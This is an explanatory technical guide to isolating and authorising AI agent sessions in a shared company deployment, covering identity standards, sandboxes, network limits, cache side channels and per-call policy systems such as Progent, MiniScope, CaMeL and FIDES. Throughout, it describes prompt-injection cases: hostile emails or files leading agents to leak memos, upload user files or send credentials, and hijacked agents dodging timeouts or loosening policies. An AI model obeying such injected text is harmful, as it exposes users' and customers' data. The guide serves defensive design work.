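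The agent signals every ten seconds that it is active. If it is idle for five minutes (the default limit), the platform stops it and deletes its identity. To keep secrets away from the model, Agyn puts each one only into the container that needs it, usually the one running a tool, and never into the container whose process drives the model.

Agyn keeps the conversation and files after deleting an agent's identity, so the next message starts an agent with a new identity and the old state. A false billing address that a stranger planted on Monday would still be there on Thursday. The timeout also applies only to idle agents, so it won't stop a hijacked agent that stays active.

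Attribution may be weaker outside the platform than inside it. In Agyn, secrets belong to the agent's definition, which several teams can share. Benkovich and Valkov describe no step that exchanges a user's login for a narrower token, so an outside customer database could record the same account for Ana and Ben unless the company adds that exchange itself. Benkovich and Valkov, who work on the product, report no measurements of security or speed. Only Agyn has every feature in their comparison with four other platforms, but the comparison lists features without testing them.

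### Where the standards stand

A company can build most of this sequence from existing standards, but no single standard covers all of it for agents. NIST began working on this gap in February 2026 with a concept paper in which Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. The proposed project covers agents inside a company but not those from untrusted outsiders, so for now it would not help Ana's company deal with a customer's agent.

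The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). One respondent, the password-manager company 1Password, sees agent identity as several problems, including attestation, enrolment and authentication (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, *NIST and AI agents*, 2026). NIST had separately asked for comments on agent security in general. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus in those comments that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several companies, including Okta and Cloudflare, wanted unique agent identities and revocation at machine speed. Some of them sell identity products, so they have a commercial interest in these measures.

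In an August post, NIST argued that companies should start with existing standards, since tightly scoped tokens that work at only one service are already possible. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. According to FedScoop, the guidelines emphasise verifying tokens, controlling their life cycle and monitoring continuously. FedScoop also reports that in the same month NIST's cybersecurity centre outlined a demonstration of how to identify and authorise agents in software development.

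The most recent statement came on 27 October, when Booth and three co-authors (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published ten tenets. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, an agent's identity should be distinct from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should go into a record that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans a practice guide with worked examples, but the project is still at an early stage. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre's project page, gives its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now use for AI.)

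MCP authorises agents mainly through OAuth, following the draft of version 2.1, so a company can apply the same token rules to MCP tools as to its other services. Newer projects address other needs. WIMSE extends the identity of running software across several systems, and a proposed OAuth extension would let a company's login service confirm a user's identity when an agent needs access to a different application. AuthZEN, from the OpenID Foundation, standardises how a tool requests an authorisation decision from an external policy decision point. Until these are widely used, a company that adopts delegated identities should expect to write some of the connections itself.

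### What identity leaves open

Narrow tokens would stop a hijacked session from emailing customer records to a stranger's address, but they would not stop an attack that uses only the permissions the session already has. Suppose customer 17's record contains internal notes on the largest discount the company would accept, and the customer's email contains text that leads the assistant to include those notes in its reply. Session 83's tokens allow it to read this record and email this customer, because the task requires both, so the customer receives the notes.

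The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a response to the concept paper, proposes adding behaviour to the credential by requiring an agent to have a safety certification before it may act in sensitive settings. Certification could keep out agents that do badly in tests, but because it would record past behaviour, it could not establish that this email will leave the model unaffected. The database log will correctly show that session 83 opened the record for Ana, but the session's identity does not indicate whether the reply helps her or gives away her negotiating position.

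## Isolating each session's runtime, files and network

Session 83's tokens limit what it can fetch from the database. But once it has fetched customer 17's record, the machine running the session holds a copy in memory and perhaps on disk. If Ben's session runs on the same machine with no barrier between the two sessions, a program in Ben's session might read that copy without contacting the database. The risk is greatest when an agent can write and run code, for example to add up figures in a spreadsheet, because hostile text in the spreadsheet can then influence which commands run.

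### Four ways to run a session

The strength of the barrier between sessions depends mostly on whether they share a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls every program's access to files, memory and the network. A sandboxed process is an ordinary program that the operating system bars from certain files and network connections. A container has its own file system and list of running programs, but shares a kernel with its neighbours. gVisor adds a second kernel that intercepts a container's requests to the machine's real one. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

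| Option | What sessions on one machine still share | What an escape requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed process | The kernel, and any files the rules leave readable | A gap in the rules, or a way to run a command outside the sandbox |
| Container | The kernel | A flaw in the kernel or in the container's settings |
| Container with gVisor | The real kernel, behind the intercepting one | A way through gVisor, then through the host's own defences |
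| MicroVM | The hardware and the hypervisor, which divides it among virtual machines | A flaw in the hypervisor |

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three of these designs in use. For the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers in a gVisor container that lasts for one session. Claude Code, a programming agent, runs on the developer's own computer in a process sandbox that allows reading, limits writing to the project folder and blocks the network by default. Claude Cowork, which does office work on the user's desktop, ran inside a full virtual machine when it was released.

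Anthropic chose the barrier partly by how well the user could supervise the agent. Unlike developers, most office workers can't judge whether a command is safe. Even developers supervise poorly when the agent asks for permission too often. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission requests, and the sandbox later cut requests by 84%. Ana can't be expected to evaluate commands, and her company runs sessions for 40 people on the same servers, so it needs one of the two stronger barriers. *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, part of Amazon Web Services' documentation for its agent platform, warns that neither processes nor containers form a security boundary between agents on the same machine.

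Stronger barriers take longer to start. Anthropic gives no figures for the delays, only descriptions such as a "low-latency" sandbox and a "full VM boot", so the company deploying the assistant should time it on both candidates before choosing. It should also prefer established products to its own code. Anthropic reports that gVisor and the hypervisors held up across its products, while the components it had built around them failed. Anthropic is describing its own systems and can report only the failures it knows about, but its account of them is detailed enough to be useful.

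### Starting empty, with only the files the task needs

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore creates a new microVM when it receives a request with a new session ID, and sends later requests with the same ID to that microVM. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, AgentCore doesn't enforce which user a session belongs to. Suppose the company's web server calls AgentCore through one AWS identity for all 40 employees and accepts whatever session ID the employee's browser sends. Ben could then send Ana's ID and have his request run inside her microVM, with her files. To prevent this, the server should look up the ID from the employee's verified login. AWS's stronger option is to give each user or group a separate AWS identity, with its own list of agents it may call.

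The new runtime should start with no customer data. The harness then mounts the files for this task, making them available inside the runtime. To settle customer 17's dispute, session 83 needs the disputed invoice and an empty folder for its output, but not the rest of the team folder. Cowork can mount files as read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion, and the invoice should be read-only. The harness also has to follow any shortcut in a mounted folder to its real location before approving the path, because a shortcut inside a permitted folder could lead to a file outside it.

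Limits on an agent's write access have to be enforced from outside the runtime. An agent can mark a file as read-only on AgentCore's persistent storage, but this has no effect because the agent is the only user in the microVM and every access check succeeds. For file systems that the customer attaches, AWS's *File system configurations for AgentCore Runtime* explains how to withhold write permission from the agent's AWS role.

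Files can also cause harm before the agent does any work. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a downloaded project's settings, which could start commands, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code read such settings only after the user accepts. Ana's harness should take its configuration only from the company, never from a mounted file.

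### Limiting where the session can send data

The runtime should block all outgoing connections except those to destinations on a list. Session 83 needs to reach only the model's provider and the gateway that sits in front of both the mail server and the customer database. It can email customer 17 only through the gateway, where the company can check the recipient.

In a February 2026 test, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded a colleague to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but also told the agent to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences are designed to catch departures from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound traffic could have stopped the transfer. The test used a single prompt, so 24 in 25 is not a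 general failure rate, but it shows why preventing such transfers can't depend on the model's judgement.

A list of permitted domains can still allow too much. Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its list included them. An outside researcher found that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain instructions and the attacker's Anthropic key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The proxy that enforced the list let the upload through because it checked only the destination. Anthropic's replacement accepts a request only if it carries the session token issued to that virtual machine.

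Ana's company would have the same gap, because the model's provider is on its list and may accept uploads from any customer. The credential broker can close it by removing any key already in a request and adding the company's own. A broker outside the runtime is also harder for hijacked code to tamper with. For cloud storage, AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* likewise recommends restricting the connection to the buckets (named storage areas) that the agent needs, because access to the whole service would include strangers' buckets.

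### Running the tools apart from the agent

A tool server is a program that carries out the agent's tool calls, such as searching a mailbox. If it runs inside the session's runtime, it can use anything available there. In AgentCore, any code in the microVM can get the credentials for the agent's AWS role from a local service. A faulty spreadsheet tool could therefore use rights that the company granted for something else. The company should keep that role's rights narrow and use a separate runtime outside the microVM for tools that need additional credentials.

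Agyn, the open-source platform with per-session certificates, runs each tool server in a separate container. Benkovich and Valkov write that the containers in a group share only the loopback interface, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. A compromised tool server can't read the other servers' files, but it can still send them requests, so each server should verify where its requests come from.

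Anthropic moved Cowork's local tool servers from the virtual machine to the user's desktop. The servers had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine and had broken when it was updated, and some needed a database on the desktop. They are now treated like any other program the user installs, and administrators decide which ones to permit. This is reasonable on a desktop with one user, but on a company server, a tool server outside the runtimes might serve 40 people and would have to keep their requests separate itself.

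Anthropic also moved the agent's loop out of the virtual machine, because the assistant couldn't respond at all when the machine failed to start. Code the agent writes still runs inside the machine, under the same file and network limits, and Anthropic judges the loss of security minimal. A company with limited resources should therefore put code execution behind the strongest barrier first.

### Destroying the runtime

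When a session completes, AgentCore terminates the microVM and clears its memory. By default, it also stops a microVM after 15 minutes of inactivity or eight hours in total. The eight-hour limit is more dependable because the agent's code can avoid the inactivity limit by reporting that it is busy with a background task, and hijacked code could keep doing so.

A session ID remains valid after its microVM stops, so the next request with that ID starts a new microVM, which can run for up to another eight hours. When the dispute is settled, the company should therefore retire the ID and cancel the session's tokens as well as stopping the microVM. Passing a running machine on to the next employee would avoid the start-up delay, but the harness would then have to find and remove every leftover file, program and credential.

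Destroying the runtime also destroys evidence, so the harness has to send its logs elsewhere while the session runs. Security teams that considered Cowork objected that their desktop monitoring software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Destroying the runtime does not erase persistent memory or anything the session has written to the team folder.

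### Separating applications within one assistant

Even in a well-isolated runtime, Ana's mail and her customers' records end up in the same context. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes an early research system that separates the applications inside one assistant. Each application runs in its own process, called a spoke, with its own model instance and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, plans which applications to use and gives each one only the data for its part. Software with no language model carries every message between the hub and the spokes.

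Spokes can't contact each other directly. If the mail application needs a file from a cloud drive, the exchange works like this:

1. The mail spoke asks the hub for a function, such as fetching a file, without learning which application provides it.
2. The hub replies with the format that the request and the answer must follow.
3. The mail spoke submits its request in that format, and the hub forwards it to the cloud-drive spoke.
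4. The cloud-drive spoke returns its answer through the hub.

The user has to consent at steps 1, 3 and 4, but can save a choice for next time. The hub also makes a plan before any application runs, and warns the user if the request isn't in that plan.

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on a version without isolation, both using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% reached a permission prompt, always with a warning. No human users took part, so the test doesn't show how many people would have heeded the warning. If users approved nearly everything, as Claude Code users did with ordinary requests, most of that 7.6% would succeed.

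On a separate set of harmless requests, the two systems gave equally accurate answers, but IsolateGPT was slower:

| Request needs | Number of requests | Average time without isolation | Average time with IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No application | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One application | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
| Several, with no exchange of data | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
| Several, working together | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

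Wu and colleagues emphasise that the added time was under 30% for about three-quarters of requests, but 62 of the 103 requests needed at most one application. Ana usually needs her mail and her customer records together, so a doubling is the better guide for her. The measured times also exclude the time a user would take to grant permissions, because the test software granted them all automatically. Starting every spoke from scratch inflated the times, and Wu and colleagues suggest several optimisations they had not yet built. In a sample of a tenth of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

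The design isn't meant to protect an application from the material it handles. A malicious email can still take over the mail spoke, which holds Ana's other messages. The spoke would need her consent to send anything or reach the customer database, so the damage again depends on how carefully she reads the request.

### What sessions share outside their runtimes

The model usually runs on a provider's servers, outside any of these barriers. Providers save money through prompt caching, which reuses a model's saved working state when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. The reply to the new request then usually starts sooner. If two customers share a cache, one can guess how the other's prompt begins, send that text, and use the response time to judge whether the guess was right.

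Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used such timings in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* to detect caches shared among all users at seven providers, including OpenAI. Fahey (2026) reports in *CacheProbe* that most providers have since separated their caches by account or organisation. He tested whether that separation holds when customers go through OpenRouter, an intermediary that forwards requests to many providers, by default under its own credentials.

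Fahey had a simulated victim send a random prompt of 4,096 tokens, then sent a prompt from another account that shared its first 95%. He repeated this 250 times for each arrangement at three providers, in November and December 2025. When both accounts contacted the provider directly, he found no sharing at any of them. Through OpenRouter's default service he found sharing at all three:

- Every response from Groq that included a cache count reported a hit.
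- Responses from Fireworks started after 0.386 seconds on average instead of 0.428, a difference far too consistent to be chance.
- OpenAI reported a hit for 4.8% of requests.

The sharing stopped when users gave OpenRouter the credentials for their own provider accounts. The providers had treated all of OpenRouter's customers as one organisation because their requests arrived under one set of credentials. Fahey used one model per provider and did not reconstruct anyone's real prompt, so he showed that the channel exists but not how much an attacker could learn through it.

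Ana's company would recreate this arrangement if its gateway sent all 40 employees' requests through one provider account. Ben could exploit it only if he could write his own prompts and time the replies. Separate provider accounts would prevent that, but separate keys within one organisation might not. OpenAI has a setting that steers different users' requests to different cache servers, but Fahey notes that two users' requests can still reach the same one. The harness could also begin each employee's prompts with a secret random value, so that no one else's prompts would match.

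Separate caches cost more because the provider has to process the company's standing instructions afresh for each one. Suppose each of the 200 sessions calls the model 20 times, every call begins with the same instructions, cached text doesn't expire, and it costs a tenth of the normal price, the discount Fahey gives for OpenAI's GPT-5 models. With one shared cache, the company pays for those instructions as if it had sent them 401 times at full price. This rises to 436 times (9% more) with a cache for each employee and 580 times (45% more) with a cache for each session. These figures leave out the rest of each prompt. Separation by employee looks like good value, since it keeps Ben from probing Ana's prompts at about a fifth of the extra cost of separating every session.

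Other shared services need the same scrutiny. A pool of database connections opened under one account has the same weakness as a shared service account. If sessions download software through a common proxy and can add files to the proxy's store, one session can leave a file for another to run.

### Tasks that need a lasting workspace

Destroying everything works well for a ten-minute billing dispute but not for a three-day review of every invoice from the past year, which would need at least nine eight-hour microVMs. AWS offers two main ways to keep the work.

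The more cautious option is to destroy the machine but save one folder. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026) announced a preview of storage that holds up to 1 GB per session and can't be reached by other sessions. When the session resumes, a new microVM restores the folder. AgentCore deletes the contents after 14 days without use or when the company updates the agent's version, so an update during the review would erase the work. AgentCore copies files to permanent storage in the background and saves the rest during an orderly shutdown. The agent should therefore record its progress regularly in case a microVM fails abruptly.

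The other option is to keep the machine. InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) reports that AWS now lets a session run for up to 14 days on a conventional virtual machine in the customer's account. Several agents can work there in a common folder and hand over work without a formal request each time. But no security boundary separates them, and AWS says all agents on one machine must trust each other. Ana's and Ben's agents should therefore never share one. A machine that runs for two weeks may also miss security updates, since AWS describes a restart as the point when a session can move to a newer system image.

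Which option is cheaper depends on how busy the agent is. The charge for a microVM depends on the processor time and memory it uses, while the longer-lived machine costs the same whether or not the agent is working, plus a management fee. An eCorpIT analysis cited by InfoQ puts the break-even point at about 24% sustained processor use. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model's replies may stay below that, making the microVM cheaper as well as better isolated.

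InfoQ also describes a mixed arrangement, in which a coordinating agent in a microVM sends only the long jobs to the longer-lived machines. The saved folder is probably enough for the invoice review, because the agent needs its notes and partial results more than a running machine. But the folder also carries data from each microVM to the next, so the harness has to save and restore the taint label with the files.

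## Limiting which tools a session can call and with what data

Session 83 now runs in a sealed machine that reaches the company's systems only through the gateway. The gateway has to allow some calls so the assistant can do its job. The rule "The assistant may send email" is too broad, because it allows both a reply to customer 17 and a message that sends customer records to a stranger.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, three widely used frameworks for building agents. By default, all three control which tools the model can use, but none checks whether each call is authorised, with its actual arguments, before running it. A company that builds on one of them has to add this check itself.

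### Checking each call

The check works like this:

1. The model proposes a call by naming a tool and its arguments.
2. The harness passes the call to the policy, together with facts that the model can't change. These include the user's verified identity and the state of the session, such as whether it has read outside text.
3. The policy, which is ordinary code, allows the call, denies it or sends it to a person for approval.
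4. The harness runs an allowed call. After a denial, it returns an error with the reason, so that the model can try something else.

Suppose the company lets Ana's assistant send email only to addresses already on the customer's record. Let K be the set of addresses on customer 17's record when the session starts. The policy is then:

- Allow `send_email` if To ∪ Cc ∪ Bcc ⊆ K.
- Deny every other `send_email` call.

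If K contains only the customer's billing office and its director, two proposed calls turn out as follows:

| | Reply to the customer | Message to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| To | Billing office | Outside address from a hostile email |
| Cc and Bcc | Director | None |
| Are all recipients in K? | Yes | No |
| Result | **Allowed** | **Denied** |

The rule has to cover Cc and Bcc, or the model could copy a stranger into an otherwise permitted message. The harness has to fetch K from the database itself, because the model might supply an address from a hostile email. K also has to stay fixed during the session. Otherwise, if the assistant may update contact details, hostile text could lead it to add an address to the record and then write to that address, and a rule that checked the current record would allow both calls.

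A policy like this needs tools whose arguments describe the action, such as who will receive an email. When an agent operates a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, its tool calls don't include a recipient to check. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the web requests the clicks produce. Ana's company can avoid the problem by giving the assistant a dedicated email tool.

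*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which to apply least privilege: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what arguments the tool receives, how much data it returns, and what rights a sub-agent receives. Limiting the returned data is an easy way to protect the discount notes in customer 17's record. If the gateway leaves those notes out when the task is a billing dispute, the assistant can't reveal them. But this works only when the company knows in advance that the task doesn't need the notes.

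### Where the policy comes from

The simplest source of a session's permissions is a fixed role with a set list of permissions, such as "account manager's assistant". Microsoft's *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) warns that an agent without role-based controls and a managed identity may reach data beyond its intended permissions. Roles are easy to audit, but Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, objects that a role gives an agent, during every task, all the tools it might need for any task. He proposes keeping the role as an upper limit and using a classifier to narrow the permissions for the current task.

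Developers can also write detailed rules by hand, like the one for customer 17. This can work very well when they know which tools to trust. But they have to write and maintain rules for every kind of task, and an omission either blocks useful work or allows a call that should be blocked.

A model can write the rules instead. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes a policy before the agent reads any outside text. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, depending on their arguments. The system checks the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

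The policy can change as the agent learns more. After a tool call, a model may propose a new policy P′ to replace the current policy P. Let C(P) be the set of all calls that P allows. An SMT solver, a program that decides logical statements mechanically, checks whether

C(P′) ⊆ C(P)

Progent applies a new policy automatically if it allows no calls beyond those already permitted. For example, once the assistant learns that only the billing office handles the dispute, it can drop the director from the permitted recipients. A policy that allows even one additional call needs approval. A hostile email might cause the model to propose adding an outside address, but the solver would detect the expansion.

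Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with hostile text planted in the data. Using GPT-4o, they measured these attack success rates:

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

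Progent kept the agent's utility about the same, and only 6% of policy updates were expansions. But the 1.0% result is little evidence about the solver, because updates were approved automatically whatever its verdict. It mostly measures how well the model that wrote the policies resisted the attacks. The 0% result depends on the assumption that the reviewer knows what to refuse. Shi and colleagues also left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, which rules on tool calls aren't designed to stop.

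*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results may cause Progent to loosen its own policy. This is a serious problem if the company approves expansions automatically, but much less of one if it denies them or reviews them carefully. The solver also misses harmful changes that narrow the policy. If the first policy allows email to any address, a hostile message could persuade the model to restrict email to the attacker's address. Progent would apply the new policy without asking anyone because it is narrower, so the first policy has to be tight already.

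Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, keep the model out of the choice of permissions. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it wants to make. A solver then finds the cheapest set of OAuth scopes that covers the whole plan:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x_v, with every planned call covered by at least one chosen scope

Here x_v is 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of operations the scope permits. Ana then decides whether to grant the scopes.

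Using a solver makes sense because models are poor at choosing scopes. When Zhu and colleagues asked five models to do it, their choices permitted between 1.04 and 2.19 times as many operations, on average, as the solver's. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. People also request more access than necessary. Zhu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when scopes covering 32 would have been enough for its tools. MiniScope added only 1–6% to the running time.

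The scopes with the fewest operations aren't necessarily the safest. MiniScope counts operations without weighing them, so it ranks a scope with one destructive operation ahead of a scope with two harmless ones, although a company can substitute its own scoring. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether only one set of scopes has the fewest operations. Scopes also don't restrict arguments; permission to send email covers every recipient, so Ana's company would still need its rule about K. And the agent writes the plan, so a hijacked agent can ask for the minimum permissions needed for an attack, and MiniScope then relies on Ana to refuse.

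The remaining option is to set the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes the plan-then-execute pattern, in which a planner turns the user's request into a list of steps and a separate executor carries them out. The executor gets only the tool for the current step, so it can't send email while it is looking up an invoice. Hostile text can't add a step to the plan, but it can still corrupt the data that one step passes to the next.

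*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the same timing to programming agents. Its system, CapScope, sets a limit on permissions before any project files or tool output reach the model, and sub-agents can receive only permissions within that limit.

### When a task needs a tool nobody foresaw

Suppose customer 17's email turns out to dispute a delivery charge. The assistant now needs the courier's tracking service, which Ana didn't mention because she didn't know about the delivery. Each source of policy handles this differently:

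| Source of the policy | What happens |
|---|---|
| Fixed role | The call fails until an administrator widens the role. Every session with that role can then use the service. |
| Developers' rules | The call fails until a developer adds a rule. |
| Progent | A model proposes a wider policy, and someone has to judge whether the need is real. |
| MiniScope | The solver finds the extra scopes, and Ana has to decide whether to grant them. |
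| Fixed plan | The plan contains no such step, and planning again would let the customer's email influence the new plan. |

AgentDojo hardly tests this, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, therefore built 60 tasks that all do. The tasks involve shopping, software projects and daily errands, and take 7.1 steps on average. Each also contains at least one helpful instruction in outside material, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

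| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% |

Tool Filter uses a model to select tools at the start and removes the rest, so it often removed one the agent needed later. Progent's policy model struggled with the larger number of tools, about 33 per task compared with 20 in AgentDojo. Its mistakes built up over long tasks until the policy blocked almost everything useful. DRIFT, which makes a plan but lets a second component approve departures from it, did best of the three but still failed a large share of the tasks.

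These results describe agents working alone. Li and colleagues told the agents in AgentDyn to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents that asked scored much lower. Ana, by contrast, could answer a question about the tracking service. The models are also old, and there were only 60 tasks. Still, the gap between AgentDojo and AgentDyn is large enough that a company should test any task-specific policy on its own changeable tasks before relying on it.

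### Allowed calls that leak data together

Suppose an internal memo attached to the record contains the company's discount limit. Even a perfect list of permitted calls wouldn't keep that limit out of a reply to customer 17, because session 83 is allowed to both read the record and email the customer. The rule about K doesn't help either, since the recipient is listed in the record.

Noyan's design bans certain combinations of permissions. The company could, for example, forbid a session that has read a customer's record from sending email. That would stop the leak, but it would also stop Ana's assistant from answering customers. A rule based only on the two permissions can't distinguish messages that contain something from the memo from those that don't.

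Information-flow control solves this by following the data. The harness attaches labels to each item, and anything derived from the item inherits them. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two labels. One marks the item as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The other lists who may read the item. If z comes from x and y, then

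readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Before sending an item d, the harness checks that

recipients ⊆ readers(d)

Suppose Ana may read both the disputed invoice and the memo, but customer 17 may read only the invoice. A reply to the customer based on the invoice alone passes the check. If the reply also uses the memo, its permitted readers are {Ana, customer 17} ∩ {Ana} = {Ana}, so the harness refuses to send it to the customer.

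Kolluri and colleagues also let a message through if the agent decided to send it before any untrusted text entered its context. This exception keeps the agent useful without allowing prompt injection. Ana's company may prefer to apply the reader check to every email, since a model can include the memo by mistake even without an injection.

A language model mixes everything it reads, so the harness can't tell which parts of the context influenced a sentence. The cautious choice is to give every output the combined labels of the whole context. Once Ana's session has read both the memo and the customer's email, everything it writes is labeled untrusted and can be shown to Ana but not to the customer. The assistant then can't reply to the customer, even to send a plain copy of the invoice.

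### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

Three designs avoid this by keeping untrusted text out of the context of the model that chooses actions. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to find the invoice number in customer 17's latest email and send the customer a copy of that invoice. The email contains hostile text meant both to make the assistant send records to an outside address and to replace the invoice number with the internal memo's number.

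Simon Willison proposed the first design, the dual-model pattern, in 2023. It uses a planner that can call tools but doesn't see untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools:

1. The planner calls the mail search. The harness stores the result in a variable, *email*, and tells the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to extract the invoice number from *email*. The harness stores the answer as *number*.
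3. The planner requests the document with that number from customer 17's record. The harness stores it as *document*.
4. The planner sends *document* to the billing office's address on the record.

The planner never receives the request to send records elsewhere, so that attack fails. But the dual-model pattern protects only the choice of actions, not the values that pass between them. The quarantined model can still return the memo's number, and the planner will then send the memo to the customer.

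CaMeL, a research system from 2025, adds the missing check. Its planner writes the four steps as a small program, based only on Ana's request. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. At step 4, it finds that *document* is a memo the customer may not read, so it blocks the email. As Kolluri and colleagues explain, such designs guarantee that every tool call either satisfies the policy or stops for a person to decide. The guarantee holds only if the labels and policies are right and the planner and tools are trustworthy.

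FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), uses similar labels but lets the planner open a variable when it needs to. If the customer's email describes a delivery problem without giving an invoice number, the planner can read the email and work out what to do next. After that, its context counts as untrusted. The planner can still send the customer the invoice, because the customer is allowed to read it, but it can no longer take actions that require a trusted context, such as changing a billing address.

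| | Dual-model pattern | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the email make the planner add an action? | No | No | Only after the planner opens the email, and the policy still applies |
| Does the design stop the memo from reaching the customer? | No | Yes, with correct labels | Yes, with correct labels |
| Can the plan respond to the email's content? | Only through restricted answers, such as one of several fixed categories | No, according to Kolluri and colleagues | Yes, but the session loses some permissions |

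*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) notes that FIDES has a formal model of its protection against untrusted influence, while the CaMeL paper left formal verification for later.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL brought the attack success rate close to zero while keeping much of the agent's utility, and the FIDES paper reports a modest loss of utility. Kolluri and colleagues say such designs can reduce task completion by up to 30% and use more tokens. Someone also has to label every data source, which for Ana's company means deciding who may read each kind of document in 480 customer records.

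CaMeL did far worse on AgentDyn. It completed 0% of tasks with all four models in the main comparison, with or without an attack. Its attack success rate was also 0%, but a system that never finishes anything would score the same. Li and colleagues blame the static program, which can't handle steps that become apparent only during the task. Their explanation is plausible, since CaMeL would fail on Ana's delivery dispute for the same reason.

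CaMeL's design may not fully explain its score of zero. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark for these defences, left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks. It also classes 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified by the user's request. If those 18 needed no new plan, a static program should have completed some of them, so unsuitable policies may have contributed to the failures. CaMeL can also request confirmation from the user, but the instruction never to ask the user ruled that out. The result is better evidence that this version of CaMeL can't handle changing tasks unattended than that information-flow control in general can't.

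That comparison did not include FIDES. Its option to open a variable should help with changing tasks, but only if the remaining steps are still permitted in an untrusted context. Otherwise, someone has to approve them.

### Human approval as a limited budget

With all of these controls, a person has to decide the hardest cases. That person can review only so many requests carefully, so a design that requires approval less often may be safer even if it requires it for fewer kinds of action. Suppose Ana's five sessions each make ten calls a day that change something or send data out. If she had to approve every call, she would review 50 requests a day, which would take about 17 minutes at 20 seconds each.

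Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, use TCR@k to measure how much human intervention an agent needs. It is the share of tasks that the agent completes with at most k interventions per task. If an assistant completes six of ten tasks alone, two more with one approval each and another with four, its TCR@0 is 60%, its TCR@1 is 80%, and its rate with unlimited approvals is 90%.

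The Prudentia paper argues that earlier tests were unfair to information-flow control because they allowed protected agents no approvals but compared them with unprotected agents that, in practice, would need a person to approve many of their actions. On AgentDojo, basic labelling cut interventions by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. Prudentia also tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can avoid unnecessary violations. It cut interventions by a factor of up to 1.9, and completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when no approvals were available. These tests contained no attacks and assumed that a person would approve every request, so they measure how often the system would interrupt someone but not how well that person would decide.

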